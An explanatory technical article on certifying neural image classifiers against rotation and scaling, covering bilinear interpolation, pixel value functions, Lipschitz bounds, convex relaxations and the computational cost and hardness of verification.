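# Certifying neural networks against rotation and scaling: why the mathematics and the computation are hard together

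## What is certified, and how a rotated image is computed

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "dog", "stop sign" or "7". It computes a score for each possible label and returns the one with the highest score. A robustness certificate for rotation is a proof that the label for a given image stays the same at every angle in a stated range, such as −10° to 10°. A certificate for scaling covers a range of factors by which the image is enlarged or shrunk. The angle or factor is called the *parameter* of the transformation.

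Some of the demand for such proofs comes from aviation, where regulators want evidence before a network goes into service. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, had runway detection during landing in mind. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, examined a network that reports to the pilot whether the runway is visible. An aircraft's camera is rarely level, and nobody can list in advance all the angles at which it will take pictures.

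Write $x$ for the original image, $g_x(\theta)$ for the same image after a rotation by the angle $\theta$, and $f_i$ for the score that the network computes for class $i$. If $c$ is the correct class, the claim to prove is

$$f_c(g_x(\theta)) > f_i(g_x(\theta)) \quad \text{for every } i \neq c \text{ and every } \theta \in [\underline{\theta}, \overline{\theta}].$$

For scaling, a factor $\lambda$ replaces $\theta$. Researchers usually compare methods by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds over the whole range.

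Even a range of one degree contains infinitely many angles, so no computer can try them all. An attack tries some of them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple attack called "worst-of-k", which picks k angles at random, runs the network on each rotated image, and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Fischer, Baader and Vechev ran this attack with 100 random angles between −30° and 30° in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a classifier with no defence fell from 91% to 26%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%.

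Those networks date from 2020 or earlier. More recent ones lose less accuracy, at least when nobody searches for the worst angle. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a preprint that still contains drafting notes, reports that on one fixed set of rotated ImageNet images, accuracy drops from 80.3% to 67.7% for a ResNet-50 network and from 83.8% to 75.4% for the newer ConvNeXt-B. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, whether the second picture in a pair was a rotated copy of the first. It was right on 99.5% of photographs, which were turned by multiples of 90°, but on only 75.6% of handwritten characters, which were turned by 10° to 90°. Recognising a rotated copy is a different task from classifying under attack, so these numbers do not replace the older ones.

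These experiments prove nothing about untested angles. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) reports both attacks and proofs for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, rotated by up to 30° either way. The attack found no failing angle for any image. The proof system, DeepG, certified 87.8% of the digits that the network had classified correctly, which left 12.2% with neither a failing angle nor a proof. A search that finds no failures is also not strong evidence of safety, because the search method may miss them. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks guided by the gradient of the network's error, which work well against changes to individual pixels, often get stuck when searching over angles and shifts. An exhaustive search over a grid of values found many more failures.

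### From target pixel to source point

A digital image has values only at the points of a grid, and rotation generally moves most of those points to places between grid points. Programs therefore work backwards from the new image. For each new pixel, they apply the inverse transformation to find its *source point* (the place in the original image from which it takes its value) and estimate the original's brightness there. Moving the original pixels forward instead could leave some pixels of the new image without a value.

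With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, the inverse matrices for a rotation by $\theta$ and a scaling by $\lambda$ are

$$R_\theta^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_\lambda^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/\lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 1/\lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

To undo a rotation, one rotates by the same angle the other way. To undo an enlargement, one divides both coordinates by the factor.

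The source point rarely coincides with a pixel. *Bilinear interpolation*, the most common remedy in this field, takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, which form the corners of its *grid cell*. Let $a$ be the fraction of the way across the cell from left to right at which the source point lies, and $b$ the fraction from bottom to top. The new pixel's value is then

$$I = (1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)\,b\,p_{01} + a\,b\,p_{11},$$

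where $p_{00}$ is the value of the lower left corner, $p_{10}$ the lower right, $p_{01}$ the upper left and $p_{11}$ the upper right. The four weights always add up to one, and a nearer pixel gets a larger weight.

Balunović and colleagues work through a pixel of an MNIST digit. They number the pixels by odd integers, so that neighbours are 2 apart, and rotate the digit by −45°. Take the target pixel at (5, 1). Both the cosine and the sine of 45° are about 0.707, so the inverse matrix gives a source point with coordinates

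$$0.707 \cdot 5 - 0.707 \cdot 1 \approx 2.83, \qquad 0.707 \cdot 5 + 0.707 \cdot 1 \approx 4.24.$$

This point lies in the cell with corners (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). The fractions are $a = (2.83-1)/2 \approx 0.91$ and $b = (4.24-3)/2 \approx 0.62$, so the four corners have weights 0.03, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.57. For this digit, the weighted average is about 0.30, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

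Scaling needs less arithmetic. Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.25 puts the source point for the same target pixel at (5/1.25, 1/1.25) = (4, 0.8). This point is halfway across its cell and nine tenths of the way up, so the two lower corners get a weight of 0.05 each and the two upper corners 0.45 each. If the lower corners have the values 0.6 and 0.2 and the upper corners 0.8 and 0.4, the new pixel is 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.58.

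A small change in the angle or scaling factor moves the source point, which changes all four weights. At a *breakpoint*, the point crosses into the next cell and different pixels enter the formula.

Near the border, the source point can fall outside the original image, so the program has to make up a value. Fischer and colleagues set every missing pixel to 0, as Engstrom and colleagues had done, which leaves black wedges in the corners of a rotated picture. Other programs repeat the outermost pixel or mirror the image. This choice can change the result. Durand and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network against a camera that swings sideways by up to 2.5°. Such a swing also changes the perspective, so it is not a plain rotation, but it leaves the same gaps at the border. The proof succeeded for 34% of the images with black filling and for 42% with repeated or mirrored pixels. At 5° the choice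 hardly mattered, since the share was below 10% with every method.

So a certificate holds for the transformation as programmed, including its interpolation rule and its treatment of the border. It does not automatically extend to a photograph taken with a tilted camera, because the camera's sensor measures the scene directly instead of averaging four pixels from an existing image.

### Why small changes to every pixel are the wrong set

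An older and much larger body of work, which would be convenient to reuse, certifies networks against small changes to every pixel: the network must give the same answer for all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some threshold $\varepsilon$. Mathematicians call this set of images a ball, although it has the shape of a box when distance is measured this way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) note in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that the usual thresholds for CIFAR-10 are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that they know of no stated reasons for these choices. Even the largest threshold lets a pixel change by only about 3% of the scale.

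If $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the ball to contain all the rotated images, the ball can be too large to certify. Rotating a white line on a black background slightly can turn a pixel just beside the line from black to white, a change of 1. A ball of radius 1 contains every image in that format, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label is constant on it.

Rotating a photograph may change its pixels less because its edges are softer, but photographs with different labels can also be close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. That is about seven times the usual threshold, which leaves room for the older kind of certificate. But if the ball around either image is enlarged to radius 0.212, it includes the other image, so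 a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a certificate for that ball, however well it handles rotation. This is the worst case, since most images are farther from the nearest image with a different label. For MNIST, which has sharp strokes, the corresponding distance is 0.737, still less than the 1 that a rotated edge can need.

The ball has a second problem, which would remain even if the classes were far apart. It lets each pixel vary independently, so almost everything in it is noise, whereas in a rotation the angle alone determines every pixel. Durand and colleagues point out that a large enough ball may contain the transformed images, but it loses the constraints that tie them together, and the bounds on the network's output become too loose to prove anything. Engstrom and colleagues also found that, in practice, robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotation are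 largely independent.

### The two stages of a proof

A proof for rotation or scaling needs a set cut closer to the transformation. The deterministic methods, those whose guarantee involves no chance, build one and then reason about the network in a separate step. (Randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier by its majority vote over randomly disturbed copies of the input, takes another route.)

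In the first stage, a program computes a *relaxation*, a simply described set that contains every image the transformation can produce and usually many that it cannot. In the second stage, a program called a *verifier* tries to prove a property of the network's output for every image in this set. Balunović and colleagues use a verifier called DeepPoly. A typical verifier computes a lower limit on the score of the correct class and an upper limit on the score of each other class, all valid over the whole relaxation. If the correct class scores at least 2.1 and no other class can exceed 1.8, the network classifies every image in the relaxation correctly, and therefore every rotated image.

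If the lower limit comes out at 1.7 instead, the result is inconclusive. The network may fail at some angle, the relaxation may contain a misclassified image that no rotation produces, or the verifier's own limits may be too loose. Durand and colleagues could certify their runway classifier on only 1% of test images under rotations of 1°. That network was not trained for robustness and may well be fragile, but the 1% is only the share of images with a successful proof, so the other 99% are not known failures.

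The field requires a method to be *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a case that is not robust. A program that checked only 0°, 1° and 2° and then certified the whole range would be unsound, because the network might fail at 0.5°. A sound method can fail to certify any number of robust cases, but one that never certified anything would be useless, which is why so much of the effort goes into making the relaxation tight.

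The simplest relaxation uses *interval bounds*, which fix a lowest and highest value for each pixel. For example, a pixel might stay between 0.2 and 0.9 for all rotations from 0° to 10°. *Linear bounds* let both limits vary linearly with the parameter. The same pixel might lie between $0.2 + 0.05\,\theta$ and $0.4 + 0.05\,\theta$, with $\theta$ in degrees, so its range at each angle is 0.2 wide instead of 0.7. Linear bounds also keep some of the connection between pixels, because the same $\theta$ appears in all of their bounds. If one pixel brightens with the angle while its neighbour darkens, interval bounds still allow an image in which both are bright, but suitable linear bounds can exclude it. As Cohen and colleagues point out, interval bounds are linear bounds with zero slope.

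Either kind has to hold at every angle, including those at which no program has computed the image. One way to get from a few computed values to a whole range is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. A function $h$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|h(\theta) - h(\theta_0)| \le L\,|\theta - \theta_0|$$

for any two angles in the range. If a pixel's value changes by at most 0.08 per degree and equals 0.5 at 3°, then it lies between 0.42 and 0.58 everywhere from 2° to 4°. A single computed image thus covers a stretch of two degrees for that pixel, provided that someone can supply the constant, and for that one has to know how the pixel's value behaves as the angle changes.

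## How one pixel's value changes with the angle or the scale

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use *pixel value function* to mean the function that gives the value of one pixel of the transformed image for each angle or scaling factor. A grey 28×28 image has 784 such functions. Most of the mathematical difficulty of rotation and scaling comes from these functions, even though each has an explicit, if long, formula.

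Place the target pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image with neighbouring pixels a distance of 1 apart, and let $r = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ be its distance from the centre. For a rotation by $\theta$, the inverse matrix puts the source point at

$$X = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta, \qquad Y = -u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta.$$

Under rotation, the source point stays at distance $r$ from the centre, so it moves along a circular arc as the angle changes, covering a length of $r$ for every radian (about 57°). Under scaling by $\lambda$, the source point is $(u/\lambda, v/\lambda)$, which moves along a ray from the centre, towards the centre as the image grows and away from it as the image shrinks.

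### The formula inside one grid cell

As long as the source point stays inside one grid cell, the same four pixels determine the value. Let $(i, j)$ be the cell's lower left corner, so that $a = X - i$ and $b = Y - j$. Multiplying out the bilinear formula gives

$$I = p_{00} + (p_{10}-p_{00})\,a + (p_{01}-p_{00})\,b + D\,ab, \qquad D = p_{00}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{11}.$$

Only the last term is not linear in the position of the source point. For scaling, $a$ and $b$ are linear in $1/\lambda$, so the pixel value is a quadratic polynomial in $1/\lambda$:

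$$I(\lambda) = A + \frac{B}{\lambda} + \frac{C}{\lambda^2}.$$

The earlier scaling example used the target pixel (5, 1), with neighbouring pixels 2 apart, and corner values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Those values happen to make $D$ zero, so the formula reduces to $1.3 - 0.9/\lambda$, which gives 0.58 at $\lambda = 1.25$ as before. If the upper right corner were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the formula would be $0.925 - 0.65/\lambda + 0.625/\lambda^2$. Both formulas hold only for factors from 1 to 5/3. At 5/3 the source point reaches the next grid line, and beyond that the value depends on a different set of corner pixels.

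For rotation the product $XY$ contains squares and products of the sine and cosine, which the double-angle identities turn into waves of half the period:

$$I(\theta) = A_0 + A_1\cos\theta + B_1\sin\theta + A_2\cos 2\theta + B_2\sin 2\theta.$$

The five coefficients depend on the target pixel, the cell and the four corner values.

Balunović and colleagues follow one MNIST pixel as the digit turns from 0° to −45°. The pixel's source point moves from (5, 1) to (2.83, 4.24), crossing one grid line after 24.7° (0.43 radians) and another after 42.7° (0.75 radians), so three different formulas describe the pixel's value over this range. In the first cell the value falls slowly, from 0.98 after a turn of 0.1 radians to 0.97 at 0.2 and 0.92 at 0.4. It falls faster in the second cell, from 0.79 at 0.5 radians to 0.44 at 0.7.

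### Kinks, and jumps at the border

The value is continuous at a breakpoint inside the image, but its slope can change abruptly. On the edge between two cells, both formulas give weight only to the two pixels that the cells share, and they give the same weighted average. If a source point moves at a steady speed along a row of pixels with the values 0, 0 and 1, the interpolated value stays at 0 up to the middle pixel and then rises.

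Batten and colleagues prove that the gap between a proposed bound and the pixel value function is in general non-convex, is non-smooth, and has a Lipschitz constant. A search that always goes downhill will find the lowest point of a convex function, which has a single valley. But a pixel value function can have a valley for every dark detail that the source point passes, and the search may stop in one that isn't the lowest. The gap is non-smooth because it has kinks, where the slope does not exist. This matters little for the Lipschitz constant, because Batten and colleagues also prove that the steepest slope away from the kinks is a valid constant for the whole range.

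The proof assumes that interpolation is continuous everywhere, including beyond the border of the image, but in some programs it is not. Suppose the outermost pixel is white and the program assigns 0 to any source point outside the image. When the source point crosses the border, the value jumps from 1 to 0. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, so a proof that relied on one there would be unsound. The default border mode in SciPy, a widely used Python library, can cause such jumps because it fills the outside with a constant and does not interpolate beyond the edges.

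Other rules avoid the jump. In the interpolation formula of Cohen and colleagues, each pixel's weight falls steadily to zero at a distance of one pixel, so the value fades to black over that distance, as if black pixels surrounded the image. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, a standard resampling function for neural networks, can repeat the border pixels or reflect the image, and both options keep the value continuous.

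A third possibility is to keep the jumps and work around them. *TSS* (2020), by Li, Weber and colleagues, certifies smoothed classifiers. It sets every source point outside the image to 0 and then needs a separate remedy for each transformation. For rotation, it blackens every pixel outside the largest circle that fits into the image. A source point inside that circle stays inside it as the angle changes, so no jump can occur. The certificate also no longer depends on the padding rule, because the mask covers everything that the rule could have filled in. The mask removes about 21% of a square image from the classifier's input.

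For scaling, jumps occur only when the image shrinks, and a whole row or column of pixels jumps at the same factor. An image of width $W$ and height $H$ therefore has jumps at no more than $W + H$ factors. The method lists all of these factors and bounds the pixel's value separately on the intervals on either side of each one.

### How fast a pixel can change

Where the function is continuous, a short calculation gives its Lipschitz constant. Moving the source point to the right changes the value at the rate

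$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial X} = (1-b)(p_{10}-p_{00}) + b\,(p_{11}-p_{01}),$$

which is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, this rate lies between −1 and 1, and the same holds for upward movement. Write $X'$ and $Y'$ for the horizontal and vertical speed of the source point, per radian of rotation. Then

$$\left|\frac{dI}{d\theta}\right| \le |X'| + |Y'| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{X'^2+Y'^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r.$$

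The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst direction, which is at 45° to the grid lines.

*TSS* gives a more general version of this result, in which the limit is $\sqrt{2}$ times the speed of the source point times the contrast, meaning the difference between the brightest and darkest corner of any cell on the point's path. For rotation, *TSS* gives a limit of $2r$ times the contrast, because its proof uses $\sqrt{2}\,r$ as the speed of the source point. The speed is actually $r$, since $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$, so this limit is about 41% higher than necessary. The error doesn't make the certificates unsound, because a limit that is too high is still valid.

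When the image is scaled by a factor $\lambda$, the source point moves at a speed of $r/\lambda^2$, and the pixel's value changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r/\lambda^2$ per unit of $\lambda$. This limit is about $2.9\,r$ when the image shrinks to 70% and $0.8\,r$ when it grows to 130%, so shrinking is harder to certify.

Both limits grow with the distance from the centre, so the outer pixels are the hardest to bound. For the corner pixel of an image with $n$ pixels on each side, the rotation limit $\sqrt{2}\,r$ is exactly $n - 1$ per radian. In a 28×28 image, that is 27 per radian, or 0.47 per degree, so the corner pixel takes at least 2.1° of rotation to go from black to white. In a 224×224 image, the usual size for ImageNet networks, it could do so in about a quarter of a degree.

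Real images may stay well below the limit. The outer pixels of an MNIST digit are mostly black, and a pixel's value does not change where the contrast is zero. Cohen and colleagues used the largest constant they found over all pixels of their test images, which for rotation was 29.0 per radian on MNIST and 22.2 on CIFAR-10. Their constant is for the gap between the pixel's value and a straight line, so it also depends on the line's slope and can exceed the corner limit, which is 27 for MNIST and 31 for the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10. The constant seems to be lower relative to the limit for photographs, which have softer edges, than for digits, at least on these two datasets.

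### How many breakpoints there are

A point that moves a distance of 1 in a random direction crosses on average $2/\pi$ vertical grid lines and as many horizontal ones. Over an angle range of $\Delta$ radians, the source point covers an arc of length $r\Delta$, so one pixel has about

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\, r\, \Delta$$

breakpoints. The average distance of a pixel from the centre is about $0.38\,n$, and there are $n^2$ pixels, which gives roughly $0.49\,n^3\Delta$ breakpoints for the whole image. The table applies these rough estimates to rotations of up to 30° either way.

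| Image | Highest possible change of the corner pixel, per degree | Breakpoints per pixel, on average | Breakpoints in the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 0.47 | 14 | 11,000 |
| 32×32 | 0.54 | 16 | 17,000 |
| 224×224 | 3.9 | 114 | 5.7 million |

Doubling the image's side length multiplies the total by eight, because the image then has four times as many pixels and each source point crosses twice as many lines.

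Symmetry, padding and masking reduce these totals. A quarter turn maps the grid onto itself, so the four pixels it carries into one another have their breakpoints at the same angles. That leaves at most about 2,800 different angles for the 28×28 image and 1.4 million for the 224×224 one. Padding removes breakpoints because a source point well outside the image enters no more cells. The circular mask in *TSS* removes about a third of the breakpoints because it blackens the corner pixels, which have the longest arcs.

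Scaling is much more orderly than rotation because the horizontal position of the source point, $u/\lambda$, does not depend on $v$. A whole column of pixels therefore reaches the next grid line at the same factor. For a 28×28 image and factors from 0.7 to 1.3, the source points cross grid lines about 7,000 times, but at no more than 65 different factors.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counts the angles that need testing under a simpler rule, which rounds each position to the nearest pixel instead of averaging four. Each pixel's value is then constant between breakpoints, so a rotation can produce only finitely many different images, and testing one angle between each pair of neighbouring breakpoints covers them all. For a 299×299 image and rotations of up to 2° either way, the paper finds that at most 95,496 angles are needed. The estimate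 above gives about 230,000 for the same case after allowing for the quarter-turn symmetry, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The paper also gives a general upper bound, the fourth power of the image's side, which allows for every source point visiting every pixel. The estimate grows only with the cube because each point moves along a circle, which passes through far fewer pixels.

With bilinear interpolation, it is impossible to check every image one by one. Between two breakpoints, the pixel's value follows a curve instead of staying constant, so there are infinitely many different images.

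### What can still be computed exactly

For one pixel and one parameter, a program can compute the pixel's exact maximum and minimum. On each piece of the scaling curve, the value is a parabola in $1/\lambda$, and school algebra finds its highest and lowest points. On each piece of the rotation curve, the slope is zero where a combination of $\sin\theta$, $\cos\theta$, $\sin 2\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$ is zero. Substituting $z = \tan(\theta/2)$ turns this condition into a polynomial equation of degree four, which has at most four solutions. The program solves the equation for every piece, adds the breakpoints and the two ends of the range as candidates, and takes the largest and smallest values. Two descriptions of the difficulty are therefore too pessimistic for this case. Cohen and colleagues call the exact set of rotated images intractable, and Batten and colleagues describe the largest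 violation of a proposed bound as computationally hard to find because the function is non-convex, non-linear and non-smooth.

The same trick finds the largest violation of a linear bound, since subtracting a straight line changes the slope only by a constant, so the equation still has degree four. For a 28×28 image, this means solving about 12,000 small equations, which a computer can do quickly.

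With two or more parameters the objection loses much of its force. Suppose an image is both rotated and scaled. The source point of a pixel then lies on the vertical grid line $X = k$ when

$$u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta = k\lambda,$$

and this is a curve in the plane of $\theta$ and $\lambda$ instead of a single breakpoint. The pieces become regions with curved borders. To find a pixel's maximum, a program has to search the inside of every region, every border and every corner where borders meet. If it wants regions in which the formulas of all pixels hold at once, it has to overlay the curves of the whole image, and the number of regions can grow with the square of the number of curves. Each extra parameter, such as a horizontal shift, adds another dimension.

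### The rotated images as a curve

Even exact limits for every pixel would not describe the set of rotated images exactly. A 28×28 image is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 dimensions. As the angle changes, all 784 numbers change together and the point traces a curve. Varying two parameters, such as an angle and a scaling factor, produces a surface. Both the curve and the surface are extremely thin compared with the space around them, and they bend every time a bright or dark detail moves across a pixel.

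The verifiers used by Balunović and colleagues, among others, require a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The midpoint of the line between two images is their average. If the range runs from −10° to 10°, every convex set that contains all the rotated images therefore also contains the average of the two most extreme ones, in which the object appears twice at half brightness, once tilted left and once tilted right. No rotation produces that picture, and a network that classifies every real rotation correctly may still misclassify it. If it does, no convex relaxation over the full range can lead to a proof.

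A convex set that contains all the true images can also contain images that the motion never produces. For example, a bright dot might move across three pixels in a row. The true images go from (1, 0, 0) through mixtures of the first two pixels to (0, 1, 0), then through mixtures of the last two to (0, 0, 1). They form two straight segments that meet at (0, 1, 0). The smallest convex set containing them, their *convex hull*, is the whole triangle between the three points. It includes (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has half-brightness at each end and none in the middle. Interval bounds are far looser because each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, so they allow the entire cube, including (1, 1, 1) with three dots and (0, 0, 0) with none.

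The convex hull of a pixel's curve also limits how tight better bounds can be. Batten and colleagues replace each straight line with several connected segments, and their bounds approach the hull as the number of segments grows.

A shorter range of angles avoids this limit. If the dot only travels from the first pixel to the second, the true images form a single straight segment, which is already convex, so the hull adds no extra images. Real arcs are rarely straight, but a short enough stretch is nearly so, and a proof can cover the full range by treating many short stretches one at a time.

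## Why the missing formula turns into computing time

Working through a range of angles in short stretches takes computing time. How much it takes depends on what a program can conclude about the angles between the ones it has tried. The argument that links the mathematical difficulty to the computational one has four steps:

1. A certificate has to hold for every parameter value in the range, and there are infinitely many of them.
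2. No simple formula describes how all the pixels behave together over the range.
3. A program therefore computes the image at finitely many parameter values. These prove something about the rest of the range only if the program also has a limit on how fast the pixels can change.
4. The number of values to compute grows with that limit, with the width of the range and with the precision wanted.

The missing formula would describe all the pixels together; a program can find the extremes of a single pixel with little computation. As a 28×28 image turns by up to 30° either way, its pixel values trace a curve with up to about 2,800 smooth pieces, which verifiers that need a convex set cannot take as input. Values computed at individual angles do not help on their own, because without a limit on how fast a pixel changes, one that is 0.5 at 0°, 1° and 2° could still spike to 1 at 0.5°.

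### How many images a program has to compute

Cut a range of width $w$ into $N$ equal cells and compute the image at the centre of each. No parameter value is then farther than $w/(2N)$ from a computed one. If a pixel has the Lipschitz constant $L$, its value differs from the nearest computed value by at most $Lw/(2N)$. To keep this error within $\varepsilon$, the program needs

$$N \ge \frac{L\,w}{2\varepsilon}.$$

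DeepG follows the same rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the program stops refining once the decisive cell is narrower than $2\varepsilon/L$.

For a pixel with $L = 20$ per radian, a range of 6° (0.105 radians) and an error of 0.01, the formula gives 104.7, so 105 cells are enough. The corner pixel of a 224×224 image, whose value can change by 223 per radian, requires 1,168 cells for the same range and error.

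Allowing a larger error $\varepsilon$ would save time but make verification harder. To stay sound, the program has to widen every pixel's bounds by $\varepsilon$, which amounts to adding a small ball of pixel noise around every rotated image. An error of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, already more than the smallest noise threshold commonly used for CIFAR-10.

Each further parameter adds its own error. In the bound that Balunović and colleagues use for a cell, every parameter contributes half the cell's width in its direction times a limit on the slope. Suppose there are three parameters, each with the same $L$ and $w$ as above, and they share the error equally. Each may then contribute only a third of 0.01, which takes 315 steps in its direction, and a uniform grid has $315^3$ cells, or about 31 million. Two parameters would need 44,100 cells and four about 31 billion. For $d$ parameters of this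 kind the count is

$$\left(\frac{d\,L\,w}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

### What an adaptive search can save

A uniform grid samples cells that cannot contain a function's maximum as finely as cells that might. A program searching for the maximum can avoid some of this work by ruling cells out. Suppose the function is 0.3 at a cell's centre and can rise by at most 0.1 within the cell. No value in the cell then exceeds 0.4, so once the program has found a value of 0.6 elsewhere, it can drop that cell and refine others.

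Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how much this saves, which had been an open problem since 1991. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum of $h$ and prove it correct to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\int \frac{d\kappa}{(\max h - h(\kappa) + \varepsilon)^{d}},$$

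where $\kappa$ runs over the parameter range. Regions where the function lies far below its maximum add little to the integral. For one parameter, a range of 6° and an error of 0.01, a constant function gives 10.5. A function with a single peak in the middle that falls by 10 per radian on both sides gives 0.8, so it needs about a thirteenth of the evaluations.

The constant function is the worst case. Every point attains its maximum, but the program can never drop a cell, because any cell might contain a narrow bump. It therefore has to check a full grid of about $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ points, a number that still grows exponentially with the number of parameters $d$. DeepG can come close to this case in practice, because the function it searches is the gap between a pixel's value and a proposed line, which becomes flatter as the line fits better.

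However, the lower bound of Bachoc and colleagues covers only black-box programs, which use nothing but $L$ and the function's values at the points they have evaluated. A program for rotation can also use the four corner pixels and the formula for the source point. Balunović and colleagues use these to compute a separate slope limit for each cell. Over a uniformly black background that limit can be zero, and one evaluation is then enough for the whole cell. If the slope in one parameter's direction has the same sign throughout the cell, the program needs to check only the edge where the function is largest. The exponent is therefore a result about black-box search methods, and nobody has derived it from rotation itself.

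### Splitting and the cost of the verifier

The count so far covers only the first stage of a proof, in which the program builds the relaxation. In the second stage, it runs the verifier. Splitting divides the parameter range into smaller ranges and repeats both stages for each one.

How much splitting the range tightens the bounds depends on the shape of the pixel value function. Over a range of width $h$, a smooth function whose second derivative is at most $M$ in size differs from the straight line joining its endpoints by at most $Mh^2/8$, so halving the range cuts this gap to a quarter. At a kink where the slope changes by $s$, the gap can be as large as $sh/4$, and halving the range only halves it. Splitting at the kink would remove the gap it causes, but under rotation the next pixel has its kink at a different angle.

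With a fixed error $\varepsilon$, splitting the parameter ranges hardly changes the number of images to compute, because each smaller range needs proportionally fewer. But the verifier has to run once for each combination of parts, so splitting each of $d$ parameters into $k$ parts takes $k^d$ runs. With three parameters, ten parts each and one second per run, one test image takes about 17 minutes and a test set of 100 images takes about 28 hours.

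If the network classifies the image correctly at every angle, splitting the range of angles finely enough leads to a proof, at least with the usual verifiers, whose own error also approaches zero as the set of images shrinks. The number of parts needed depends on how small the correct class's lead gets. Where the lead is very small, the ranges of angles have to be very small too.

Cohen and colleagues say that splitting the range into more sub-ranges is a very effective way to gain precision. They observe that tools with fast but loose bounds split heavily, while DeepG and the method of Batten and colleagues, which compute tighter bounds more slowly, avoid splitting too much. A comparison of two tools therefore means little unless it includes how finely each one split the range.

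### The network is hard to verify by itself

The time a single verifier run takes is a separate difficulty, which would exist even without rotation. Most of the networks concerned consist of *ReLU* units, which leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's output is a linear function of the image. But even the small network on which Balunović and colleagues tested rotated MNIST digits has 9,618 units, and the number of conceivable combinations of states doubles with every unit.

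Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input in a given set violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always find one or rule one out in time polynomial in the size of the problem. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), the problem is already hard for networks with two layers.

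*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy, so the difficulty does not always depend on precisely chosen weights. Even when noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and they may be much easier.

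Verifiers such as DeepPoly avoid the problem by giving up exactness. They run in polynomial time, but because the problem is hard, they sometimes fail to find a proof and return no answer. A user who wants fewer failures needs more splitting or a slower verifier.

### What changes when the input has one dimension

These hardness results let the number of input dimensions grow without limit. A rotation has one parameter, which ought to help. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, examined how the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of layers $\ell$. If the set of inputs has flat sides, a simple algorithm can list all the regions on which the network is linear and check each of them. Its running time is

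$$n^{(\ell-1)d} \cdot \text{poly}(N),$$

where $n$ is the largest number of units in a layer, $N$ is the length of the problem's description in bits, and poly stands for some polynomial. With three layers, 100 units per layer and one input dimension, the first factor is $100^2$, or 10,000. With the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it is $100^{1568}$.

The running time is therefore polynomial for one dimension and a fixed number of layers. Froese and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a single input dimension. The proof encodes many choices as the digits of one number. The first layers of a specially built network extract the digits one by one, and the remaining layers check whether the choices solve a logical puzzle. Moving along a single line then amounts to trying every possible solution. Under a standard assumption about how hard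 such puzzles are, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

A rotation traces a curve, so the algorithm for flat-sided sets does not apply to it directly, but the idea carries over in principle. Between two breakpoints, every pixel is a combination of a constant, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. A unit in the first layer adds up multiples of pixels, so its input has the same form. As long as no unit switches, the same holds for every later layer and for the scores. A program could find the next switch by solving equations of degree four, update its formulas and repeat until it reaches the end of the range. This would give an exact answer without any relaxation.

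A unit can switch at most four times in each stretch of the curve where the formulas of the layer below stay the same. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a curve of 2,800 pieces, this allows at most about 1.1 million switches, which a computer can handle. Each additional layer can multiply that number by several hundred. Froese and colleagues write that it is unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small, and whether trained networks satisfy them.

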